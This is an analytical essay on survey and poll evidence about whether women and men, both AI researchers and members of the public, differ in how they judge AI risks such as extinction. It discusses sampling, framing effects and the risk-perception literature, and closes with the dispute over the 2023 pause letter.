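If women are more worried than men, a survey in which most respondents are men will give a lower figure than one with equal numbers. Reweighting shows how much lower. It counts each group's answers in proportion to the size the group should have, rather than the size it had in the sample. With women and men at half each, the share of NLP researchers who find a catastrophe plausible becomes:

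0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × 32 = 39 per cent

Raising women's share from 27 to 50 per cent increases the result only from 36 to 39 per cent, because the shift equals the 14-point gap between the groups multiplied by the 23-point increase in women's share. Even a survey of women alone would have found 46 per cent, so on these figures, having more women in the field would not produce a majority that expects catastrophe.

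The unweighted figure of 36 per cent is the better estimate of what NLP researchers thought in 2022, because the share of women in the survey was about the same as in the field. The reweighted figure of 39 per cent estimates what researchers would say if the field had equal numbers of women and men and the additional women thought like those already in it. They might not, since women who enter a field after it has changed its admissions or hiring could have quite different views from the minority who entered before.

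### The probability of extinction

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for numerical estimates. In October 2023, they wrote to everyone they could find who had published the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They paid $50 for each completed survey, and 2,778 people replied, or 15 per cent of those with working addresses. About one in ten respondents was a woman.

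Every respondent divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run outcomes of "high-level machine intelligence" (AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people), ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent then received one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The means for those three questions come from the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

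| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers show two clear framing effects. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from all of them together. Yet the group asked about losing control gave higher estimates, and with so many respondents the difference is unlikely to be chance. Mentioning a particular route to disaster probably made the disaster easier to imagine. In the first row, an "extremely bad" outcome includes extinction, and respondents had to assume that very powerful AI exists. That question should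 therefore have produced the highest mean, but it produced the lowest, perhaps because respondents had to divide 100 per cent among good and bad outcomes.

A difference of a few points between women and men would therefore be no larger than the differences that wording produces. The only result Grace and colleagues reported by gender was that women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. This comparison seems to come from a random sample of 369 respondents whose gender the researchers inferred from public information. If about a tenth of them or slightly fewer were women, the comparison included only about 25 to 40 women. The tables compare estimates of extinction by region, type of employer and how much people had thought about the subject, but not by gender.

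Even a full breakdown by gender would be imprecise. The first of the three extinction questions had 1,321 answers, and if 8 per cent came from women, that is about 105 women. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23 points, so the women's average would have to differ from the men's by between 6 and 7 points to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That would be a large gap given the overall mean of 16 per cent, and the survey could easily miss a moderate one.

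These results and those of the NLP survey, in which women were more likely than men to call a catastrophe plausible, can both be right. The NLP result depends only on how many people consider a catastrophe plausible, while an average probability also depends on how high each person's estimate is. Suppose ten women each put the chance of catastrophe at 4 per cent, while seven men put it at zero and three put it at 20 per cent. All the women but only three of the men might call a catastrophe plausible, yet the women's average would be 4 per cent and the men's 6 per cent. The researchers surveyed may or may not have answered this way.

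### Who did not reply

Women were less likely than men to take part in the AI Impacts survey. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues reported that women's likelihood of responding was 66 per cent of the base rate, meaning the average for everyone invited. They corrected this in the final version, of October 2025, to say that women were 66 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The correction barely changes the implied response rate for women. If a tenth of the non-respondents were women, the new wording implies that about 10 per cent of the women invited replied, compared with between 15 and 16 per cent of the men.

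Having too few women in the sample can have changed the overall results only slightly. If women should have been 10 per cent of the sample but were only 7 per cent, and their average estimate of the risk of extinction was 5 percentage points lower than men's, including the missing women would lower the overall average by 0.15 percentage points.

The more serious problem is non-response bias within each gender, which arises when, for example, the women who answer hold different views from the women who don't. This can produce a gap in the survey even when women and men are equally worried. Suppose 30 per cent of each gender is worried about extinction. All men reply at a rate of 15 per cent, as do worried women, but other women reply at only 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 women, 45 worried ones and 70 others take part, so the survey finds that 39 per cent of women are worried, compared with 30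 per cent of men. Reweighting cannot remove this error, because it gives more weight to all the women who replied, and 39 per cent of them are still worried.

Grace and colleagues tried to keep people's opinions about AI from affecting whether they took part. They described the subject only as the future of AI progress, paid every respondent, and sent several reminders. Only about 10 per cent of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which suggests that enthusiasts and campaigners did not fill the sample. Michael and colleagues had less protection against self-selection, because people found their survey through advertisements, and 37 per cent of respondents came from Twitter.

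### The main worry

O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint website, and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but this counts everyone who started the survey. About 5 per cent finished it. The analysis covers 4,260 people, 18 per cent of them women and 81 per cent men.

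In all, 3,718 people described their main worry in their own words. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some in up to three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). The figure for existential risk was 3.4 per cent.

Only 8 per cent of women researchers named bias, meaning unfair results from AI systems, but that was twice the share of men (4 per cent). If women and men answered the question at equal rates, about 670 women and 3,000 men did so, and a difference this large would hardly ever arise by chance in groups of that size. Women were also more likely than men to think it important that regulators consider how AI affects different groups.

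The paper does not report whether women and men differed in naming existential risk. O’Donovan and colleagues ran their comparisons selectively and mentioned only some of the results, so their silence is not a finding that the two groups agreed. It is possible to work out how large a gap they could have detected. When a share p of all respondents gives an answer, the standard error of the difference between two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ is:

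√[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

With p = 0.034, n₁ = 670 and n₂ = 3,000, the standard error is just under 0.8 percentage points. A survey has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap 2.8 times as large as its standard error, which here means a gap of 2.2 points. If 5.2 per cent of women and 3.0 per cent of men had named existential risk, the team would probably have found a significant difference. If the figures had been 4.4 and 3.2 per cent, it probably would not have, even though women would have been more than a third more likely than men to name it. The survey could therefore rule out a gap as large as the one for bias, but not a smaller one.

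The 3.4 per cent also depends on how the team divided up the answers. Separate categories cover alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). Some of those answers concern a permanent loss of human control, which researchers usually count as existential risk. Adding these four categories to the 3.4 per cent gives 12 per cent, which is too high, because some answers fall into more than one category and others concern milder problems. The true figure is between 3.4 and 12 per cent. In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the survey's main coder acknowledges that more people worried about control and alignment than named existential risk, and that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

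Beliefs about AGI made a greater difference than gender did. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were five times as likely as those who did not to name existential risk or alignment (5 per cent against 1 per cent), while women were twice as likely as men to name bias. A researcher's expectations of what AI will become therefore probably predict concern about extinction better than gender does.

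### Optimism and risk

One of the widest gaps in the four surveys is over benefits. In Pew's survey, 63 per cent of the men and 36 per cent of the women expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States. This 27-point difference is too large to be explained by chance, since sampling error would be about 8 points either way even if only 15 per cent of the 1,013 experts had been women.

All three surveys suggest that women in AI are less enthusiastic than men about what it will achieve, though the surveys covered separate groups of researchers, in different years and with differently worded questions. Men in NLP were more likely than women to agree that their field would do good in future, although 87 per cent of all respondents agreed. Women in the AI Impacts survey expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

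This is not evidence that women expect AI to end in disaster, since a researcher who doubts that AI will do the country much good may think it will have little effect of any kind. Many optimists also take catastrophe seriously. Grace and colleagues found that 48 per cent of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one. In the NLP survey, 23 per cent of respondents agreed both that the field's future impact would be good and that a catastrophe was plausible. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, which found that the largest group of AI scientists, 40.9 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits.

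Optimism and worry about catastrophe are still related. In the NLP survey, 32 per cent of those who expected the field to do good thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60 per cent of those who did not. Women's lower optimism might explain part of the 14-point gap on catastrophe. But worry about catastrophe might also make women less optimistic, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first.

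### Gaps that come from different jobs

The share of women in AI varies by subfield. A gap between women's and men's views of risk may therefore come from differences between subfields, even if women and men within each subfield agree. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, researchers in subfield A study how AI affects society, and those in subfield B design algorithms.

| | Women | Women who expect a catastrophe | Men | Men who expect a catastrophe |
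|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subfield A | 200 | 120 (60%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Subfield B | 100 | 20 (20%) | 600 | 120 (20%) |
| Both | 300 | 140 (47%) | 800 | 240 (30%) |

In this invented example, women and men in the same subfield are equally likely to expect a catastrophe. Women overall are still 17 points more likely to expect one, because two thirds of them work in the subfield where more researchers expect one, compared with a quarter of the men. The real gap in the NLP survey is slightly smaller.

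None of the surveys rules out this explanation for its results. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the raw percentages of women and men who named bias, and their sample included both social scientists who study AI and engineers who build it. If women were more common among the social scientists, that alone could produce some of the gap. In the NLP survey, region had a greater effect than gender on whether respondents thought a text-only model could understand language. In the United States 61 per cent thought so, compared with 31 per cent in Europe, so an apparent gender difference could come from where women and men worked.

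Comparing women and men in the same subfield, sector and region can correct for composition effects, but it takes a large sample. Michael and colleagues recorded subfields, and the smallest had about 20 respondents, so if a quarter were women, there were only about five. If some women chose to study the harms of AI because they were already worried about them, adjusting for subfield also removes part of a real difference of opinion. A composition effect can also hide a gap, if women are more worried than men in every subfield but are concentrated in subfields where researchers worry less.

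### Familiarity with the arguments

Researchers may also disagree because some have never encountered the arguments for existential risk. In *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety concepts. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and stay switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Yet 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which means that many experts accepted there was a problem without knowing one of the main arguments for it.

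The AI Impacts survey has a similar result. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median estimate of 9 per cent for extinction, and those who had thought little gave 5 per cent. This difference is safer to rely on than the much larger one in another of the survey's tables, where 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 per cent chance, compared with 34 per cent of those who had thought little. If those figures were right, the first group's median for an extremely bad outcome would have to be above 10 per cent, but the paper gives it as 5 per cent.

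Neither result proves that learning the arguments makes people worry. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think a lot about a danger because it already worries them. Sceptics may also look into an idea less once they have decided it is wrong. Comparisons by gender would be more useful if surveys asked each respondent which arguments they know. If women and men who knew the same arguments gave the same estimates, a gap in the overall figures would be evidence of a difference in what they had read, not in their judgement.

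### The dispute over how to ask

The AI Impacts and UCL teams disagree about what a survey of researchers should measure. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a probability of extinction makes the AI Impacts findings less valuable. They say the question treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that AI Impacts concentrates on existential risk.

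Part of this criticism is right. A specialist in computer vision has no special training in forecasting humanity's future, and the framing effects suggest that many respondents had no firm estimate in mind. Grace and colleagues concede both points. They write that the forecasts are not a reliable guide to the truth, and they gave random groups different wordings so that readers could see how much the wording mattered. The complaint that they hid disagreement is weaker, because the paper shows hundreds of individual answers, and respondents' estimates ranged from extremely optimistic to extremely pessimistic.

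The UCL question asked researchers for one main worry, so the answers do not show what else worried them. A researcher could name misinformation, which is already happening, and still put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent. The 3 per cent figure shows that researchers seldom put the existential threat first, and Karanam goes too far in concluding from it that they are not concerned about the threat.

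The two surveys agree on priorities more than the dispute suggests, because researchers in both worried most widely about harms that are already visible. In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. Respondents most often chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for false information (86 per cent) and the manipulation of public opinion (79 per cent). Many also gave extinction a probability that would alarm most people if it applied to an aircraft or a medicine.

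Each format could produce a different gender gap. Women might name bias first more often than men but give the same probability of extinction. The UCL format would then show a difference, while the AI Impacts format would not. A journalist who cited only one survey could report that women in AI have different concerns from men or that they don't, depending on which one they cited.

All the answers are also at least two years old, and researchers' expectations can change quickly. Grace and colleagues found that the forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys. Researchers' views on risk may have changed since then, and by different amounts for women and men.

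A new survey could settle much of this at modest cost. Respondents would give their main worry and their estimate of the probability of extinction, with the two questions in random order, and report their gender, subfield and familiarity with the arguments. If answers varied as much as they did in 2023, about 330 women and 330 men would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in the average estimate. Comparisons within subfields would require more people. O'Donovan and colleagues had more than 700 women in their sample, so it should be possible to find enough respondents.

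## What the public says, and why women and men differ on risk

Women in the general public, like women in AI research, are less enthusiastic about AI than men. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August poll of 1,128 American adults, 34 per cent of the men and 16 per cent of the women felt positive about it. But men and women answered almost alike when YouGov asked people to choose up to three things most likely to cause human extinction: 16 per cent of the men and 17 per cent of the women chose robots or AI. People can dislike AI without expecting it to kill everyone, so a poll about attitudes to AI is a poor guide to beliefs about extinction.

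### Enthusiasm and extinction in the polls

Other pollsters have found the same gap in enthusiasm. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) draws on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults. Pew's table *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) shows what those adults expect over the next 20 years.

| Poll | Answer | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2025 | Feels positive about AI | 16% | 34% |
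| YouGov, 2025 | Feels negative about AI | 43% | 35% |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | AI will be positive for society | 11% | 22% |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | AI will be negative for society | 43% | 36% |
| YouGov, 2025 | AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction | 17% | 16% |

In both polls, women and men differ more in optimism than in pessimism. YouGov found women 18 points less likely than men to feel positive but only 8 points more likely to feel negative, with most of the remaining difference coming from more women feeling neither. In the same poll, 68 per cent of men and 44 per cent of women said they understood the issues surrounding AI at least fairly well, though men may rate themselves more generously.

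The figures for extinction are nearly equal, but the difference between women and men has a margin of error of almost 6 points, allowing for how YouGov weighted its sample. Women might therefore be up to 7 points more likely than men to choose AI, or up to 5 points less likely. This rules out a gap as wide as the one in enthusiasm, but there could still be a modest gap.

### Other ways of asking about extinction

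YouGov's respondents, like those who answered the UCL question about researchers' main worry, ranked dangers rather than estimating how large they were, so someone who thinks extinction almost impossible could still choose AI. Men were more likely than women to choose an asteroid (27 per cent against 17), and each man who did so had one fewer choice left for AI.

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to end humanity in the next 100 years, without suggesting any answers. It estimated that 9 per cent of the public would mention AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change and 42 per cent for nuclear and similar weapons. Men were more likely than women to name those weapons and less likely to name climate change. Men also tended to mention AI slightly more often, but that difference could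 be due to chance.

Polls that ask about worry produce much higher figures. In April 2023 YouGov found that 46 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. A larger YouGov poll a few days earlier had given the same result, even though it first mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". When YouGov offered a list of causes that year, only about 17 per cent chose AI. YouGov's article on the April polls compares people by age and by how often they used AI, but not by gender.

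Among frequent users of AI tools, 63 per cent were worried about extinction, compared with 37 per cent of people who had never used them. Men used AI more than women at the time, which could have hidden a gap in worry between women and men with similar habits. But young people were much more worried than old people and probably used AI more, so age may explain the link between use and worry. In that case, men's greater use may not have hidden any gap.

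The closest thing to a survey of worry by gender is a small American study that Travis M. describes in *What concerns people about AI?* In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 people to rate their concern about 16 possible problems from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). One was superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. About half the participants read a full description, which included a warning that losing control of such a system could end all life on Earth.

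A model that included gender and eleven other traits, among them age, education, income, politics and religion, explained only 8 per cent of the variation in people's average concern. Being a woman predicted slightly more concern. Its correlation with concern about autonomous weapons was 0.17, as was its correlation with concern about inequality, so gender accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in each. The study listed no such correlation for superintelligence, but it included only correlations stronger than 0.15, so the one for superintelligence could be almost as strong as the other two.

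The pattern in YouGov's 2025 poll therefore holds across some changes of wording. Women and men differ little when they choose from a list of causes, when they write their own list, and probably when they rate their concern about superintelligence. A gender gap could still appear when people estimate probabilities, which researchers did in the AI Impacts survey but respondents did not do in any of these formats.

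### Risk aversion, jobs and an experiment

In *Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues tested two explanations for women's lower enthusiasm for AI: that women are more averse to risk in general, and that AI threatens them more. They surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians from YouGov's opt-in panel, according to Hedrih's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (2026). The survey took place in November 2023, according to Caltech, where one of the researchers works.

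Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side's *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, so the women's average was 11 per cent higher. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) instead reports that women were 11 per cent "more likely" to think the risks outweigh the benefits, which is a different claim. Both averages were just below the midpoint of the scale, so the typical woman was not especially alarmed.

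To measure risk aversion, Borwein and colleagues offered a choice between $1,000 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of $2,000. The average payment is the same, because half of $2,000 is $1,000. Anyone who prefers the certain money is therefore giving up nothing on average to avoid the risk. Economists explain this preference with a utility function, u, which measures how much a sum of money is worth to someone. A person takes the certain payment if:

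u(1,000) > ½u(2,000) + ½u(0)

If u is the square root, the certain $1,000 has a utility of 31.6 and the gamble only 22.4. A certain $500 also has a utility of 22.4, so this person would give up the gamble for as little as $500.

Women chose the certain $1,000 more often than men did. Among people who chose the gamble, women and men gave AI similar ratings, and a clear gap appeared only among those who took the certain money. This only partly supports the explanation from risk aversion. If women were more sceptical only because more of them are risk-averse, women and men who made the same choice should have given AI similar ratings in both groups. Perhaps the women who took the certain money disliked risk more than the men who took it. We can't tell from a single choice, because someone who would give up the gamble for as little as $300 and someone who would want at least $900 would both take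 the $1,000.

The measure may also exaggerate the difference between women and men. IZA World of Labor's *Gender differences in risk attitudes*, a research review, concludes that the gender gap in risk aversion is smaller than economists used to think and varies with the method used to measure it. The gap tends to appear when one of the options is risk-free, such as the certain $1,000.

The evidence on exposure is weaker. Borwein and colleagues used education as their main measure of exposure, reasoning that people with degrees can adapt more easily when AI changes their work. People without degrees saw more risk in AI, but women saw more than men at the same level of education. Women are also overtaking men in education, so this measure alone would predict that women feel safer. In a further analysis based on occupations, women's jobs were more exposed than men's, largely because many women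 do clerical, administrative and service work.

The experiment gives the best evidence of cause and effect. Respondents read about a company considering generative AI, and Borwein and colleagues varied the stated chance that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed. When the chance was 100 per cent, women and men supported the company's plan about equally. As the chance fell, support dropped among both, but faster among women. At 30 per cent, women's average support was 2.63 out of 5 and men's was 2.98.

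Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". That is plausible, but the experiment changed the expected result as well as the uncertainty. Suppose a company gains ten jobs if the plan works and loses ten if it fails. With a 100 per cent chance of success, the expected result is a gain of ten jobs, and with a 30 per cent chance it is a loss of four (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10). Even someone who did not mind uncertainty would support the plan less at 30 per cent. Women may have reacted more strongly because they disliked the uncertainty, expected to be among those who lost their jobs, or cared more about the people who would.

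Risk aversion fits the polls in one respect, because it can make people dislike a gamble more even if they don't think the bad outcome is more likely. Women could therefore be less keen on AI than men while giving the same probability of extinction. Nobody has tested this by asking the same people both the lottery question and a question about extinction.

### Worry and the use of AI

*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) analysed 9,172 responses to a British government survey from 2023 and 2024, and found that 20.9 per cent of men and 15.5 per cent of women used generative AI at least once a week for personal purposes. The gap was wider among people who worried about AI's effects on society, particularly on mental health and the environment. It exceeded 45 percentage points among young people with good digital skills and many such worries. This last figure is less reliable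 because so narrow a group contains few people, and comparing many small groups will produce some large gaps by chance.

Stephany and Duszynski also trained separate models to predict women's and men's use of AI from their other survey answers. A combined measure of perceived risks to society was more useful for predicting women's use than men's. The survey had not questioned the same people twice, so they matched people from 2023 with similar people from 2024. Greater optimism about AI's effect on society was associated with a larger rise in use among women than among men. Worry may keep women from using AI, but using AI may also reduce worry, and matching different people from two years cannot distinguish between these explanations.

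Stephany and Duszynski argue that women's hesitation may be a reasonable response to real harms, and that nobody should treat men's behaviour as the standard. Doubts about AI have not stopped American women from using it. Pew Research Center found that 47 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men used chatbots in 2026, compared with 28 and 39 per cent in 2024, although the wording of the question had changed. Women remained more sceptical than men.

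### The "white male effect"

Women saw more danger than men in many technologies long before chatbots existed. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) asked in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* whether this was true of all women and men or only some. They interviewed 1,512 Americans by telephone in the winter of 1992–93. Respondents rated 25 hazards, including nuclear power, pesticides, cigarettes and suntanning, from 1 (almost no health risk) to 4 (high risk).

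White women gave significantly higher ratings than white men for all 25 hazards. Among non-white respondents, women and men differed significantly on only one, stress. White men gave lower average ratings than the other three groups, a pattern researchers now call the white male effect. But the interviews included only 214 people who were not white, so a gap between women and men in that group would have had to be more than twice as large as one among white people to count as significant.

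Flynn and colleagues then looked for the white men who accounted for the group's lower average. They removed white men one at a time, starting with the one who gave the lowest ratings, until the average for those remaining equalled the average for everyone else. They had to remove 246 of the 616 white men, or 40 per cent, although a follow-up study, *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000), gives the share as 30 per cent.

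Closing the gap by removing the lowest scorers doesn't show that these men were a distinct group, as later researchers have described them. Removing enough low scorers would have closed the gap even if every white man had rated each hazard just a little lower than other people did. The evidence that the 246 men were unusual has to come from their other answers, some of which are in the table.

| | The 246 white men | Everyone else |
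|---|---|---|
| Has a college degree | 42.7% | 26.3% |
| Is politically conservative | 48.0% | 33.2% |
| Trusts the experts who build, run and regulate nuclear plants | 62.6% | 39.7% |
| Trusts government and industry to manage technological risks | 48.0% | 31.1% |
| Thinks the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights | 42.7% | 30.9% |
| Opposes letting residents close a badly run nuclear plant | 50.4% | 25.1% |

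Even these differences are hard to attribute to being white and male. The comparison group included 124 women and non-white men who had rated the hazards as low as some of the 246 did. Flynn and colleagues did not compare these 124 people with the 246, so the table may partly reflect views common to anyone who sees little danger.

### Trust, power and cultural identity

The results count against a purely biological explanation. If women saw more danger because they give birth, for example, non-white women should have differed from non-white men too. Schooling does not explain the gap either, since race and gender still predicted people's ratings after Flynn and colleagues adjusted for education, income, politics, age and whether there were children at home.

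Flynn and colleagues suggested that differences in power and trust explain the gap instead. White men may see less risk in the world because they "create, manage, control, and benefit from ...", while women and non-white men have less control and receive fewer of the benefits. Flynn and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not fully test this explanation. It is also hard to tell whether trust lowers perceived risk or the reverse, because a person who thinks nuclear plants are safe has good reason to trust the people who run them. Later research found that feeling vulnerable and distrusting the authorities did matter, but that gender and race still predicted perceived risk after accounting for those feelings.

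In *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (2005), Kahan, Braman and colleagues proposed that people judge dangers in ways that protect the standing of the group they identify with. They placed people on two scales. One runs from hierarchical (duties and rewards should depend on a person's position) to egalitarian, and the other from individualistic (people should fend for themselves) to solidaristic. A hierarchical, individualistic man whose status comes from industry or hunting has a motive to dismiss claims that factories or guns are dangerous, while an egalitarian who resents the power of industry has a motive to believe them.

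This theory does not assume that women always fear risks more than men do. Kahan and colleagues expected hierarchical women to be most defensive about motherhood and the home, which is one reason their survey covered abortion as well as guns and the environment. In their sample of 1,800 Americans, gender and race influenced perceived risk only in combination with outlooks that assign different roles to women and men, or to white and Black people. The final version of the paper, *Culture and Identity‐Protective Cognition* (2007), is now a standard account of the white male effect. But one survey cannot show that people adopt their views of risk to protect their status, because where someone grew up could shape both their outlook and their view of guns.

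The theory may not apply to AI, because AI does not divide Americans the way nuclear power did. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that men saw less risk than women in AI generally, in driverless cars and in AI that makes medical diagnoses. But conservatives saw more risk than liberals in the cars and the diagnoses, whereas the white men who saw little danger in 1992–93 were unusually conservative. The Clearer Thinking study found no link between politics and overall concern.

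In the 2025 YouGov poll, 37 per cent of Black respondents and 23 per cent of white respondents felt positive about AI, the opposite of what the white male effect would predict. YouGov questioned only 145 Black people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A proper test would also require results for white and Black people divided by gender, which the tables do not give.

### Women and men scientists on nuclear risk

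*Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997), by Richard Barke, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Paul Slovic, found that male scientists saw substantially less risk in nuclear technologies than female scientists did. The researchers sent a survey to randomly chosen members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico who belonged to its biological or physical science sections. They studied scientists because the gap should disappear among them if women worried more about technology only because they knew less about it. Neither scientific training nor attitudes to nature and technology explained the difference.

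Life scientists also saw more nuclear risk than physical scientists. The effects of field and gender were additive, meaning that each contributed separately. The following example uses invented ratings from 0 to 10.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical scientists | 5 | 4 |
| Life scientists | 6 | 5 |

Women's ratings are one point higher in each field. If 80 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men are life scientists, the women's overall average is 5.8 and the men's is 4.4. The gap is then 1.4 points, of which 0.4 is a composition effect and 1 point is the difference between women and men in the same field.

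A gap among biologists is weak evidence about whether specialists would agree, because a biologist may know little more about nuclear waste than a well-read member of the public. But male and female physical scientists disagreed too, and Kahan and colleagues cite several studies that found a gender gap even among scientists who specialise in assessing risks.

### From nuclear scientists to AI researchers

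Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic give the best reason to expect that technical training will not remove every gender gap among AI researchers. It has not removed the gap in optimism, since women and men in Pew's survey of AI experts were 27 points apart on whether AI would be good for the United States, more than twice the gap in the public's expectations for society in 2026. Slovic argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) that values influence scientists' views of risk as they do the public's, particularly when scientists are working at the limits of their expertise. Training may therefore matter least for the largest risks, such as human extinction, in which nobody has much expertise.

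But a question about nuclear risk differs from one about the probability of extinction. By 1997 people had lived with reactors for decades and had seen accidents. A scientist who called nuclear waste a high risk could have meant that an accident was likely, that it would be terrible, or that nobody should have to live near the waste. Women and men might agree about how likely an accident was but disagree about whether anyone should have to live near the waste. The AI Impacts question is only about how likely a disaster is, so it leaves less room for differences in values.

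The explanations for the public's views don't all apply equally well to women who do AI research. Exposure to job losses applies least, since it concerns clerical and service workers. Risk aversion may also matter less, because a woman who has chosen to work in a fast-changing, mostly male field may be more comfortable with risk than most women. But the women who answered the nuclear survey had also chosen careers in science, and their answers still differed from the men's.

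The white male effect is especially hard to apply to AI researchers, because almost all the research on it is American, while AI researchers come from all over the world and many of the men are not white. If women and men outside the white majority see risks alike, an international survey of AI researchers should find a small gender gap. But Flynn and colleagues put everyone who was not white into one category, and Kahan and colleagues mention a later study in which Taiwanese-American men rated technological risks low, as white men did, while Taiwanese-American women did not. The effect therefore gives no firm prediction for a field with so many researchers from Asia.

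A gap between women and men would not show who had judged the risk correctly, either. Scientists tend to worry less about technology than the public does, which might suggest that the calmer men are right. Scientific American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks* objects that most scientists are white men, and that women and people of colour are harmed more often when something goes wrong. Unequal harm gives people a good reason to judge pollution differently, but a much weaker reason to disagree about extinction, which would kill women and men alike.

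## What prominent women researchers have argued about AI risk

The best-known women in AI disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI, much as the best-known men do. Those who object to the attention it receives make three claims: that extinction is implausible, that present harms matter more, and that talk of extinction serves AI companies. None of these claims implies the others. Someone who thinks extinction fairly likely could still want governments to deal with wrongful arrests first, and a company could profit from warnings about a danger that is real.

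### The pause letter and the reply

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale dangers, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) reports that more than 30,000 people signed it. The letter, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asks whether people should automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might replace humans, or "risk loss of control of our civilization".

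The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about large language models, and four of its authors objected within days. The four, all women, were Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute; Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington; and Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), they wrote that the letter steered attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from what companies were already doing. As examples, they listed the exploitation of workers, data taken on a huge scale, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

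They also argued that describing software as a mind hides who is responsible for it, because "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media, and answer for what their systems produce. They said gig workers, migrants, artists and the people who filter disturbing material for AI companies should have a say.

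The reply goes too far in saying that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter included a question about jobs, and Gebru and colleagues themselves welcomed its proposal for watermarks on synthetic media. But a pause would have done little about existing products. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) confirms that the letter did not call for anyone to stop using systems already on the market.

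Gebru and colleagues blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks. Many people who worry about extinction hold that view, but the worry doesn't depend on it. If AI might kill everyone within a few decades, concern for people alive now is reason enough to worry.

On which risks to prioritise, Margaret Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Joy Buolamwini and Gebru measured one such harm in a study of software that classifies faces, described in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). The software made errors on up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8 per cent of white men. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who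 was eight months pregnant, after a false facial recognition match and held her for 11 hours.

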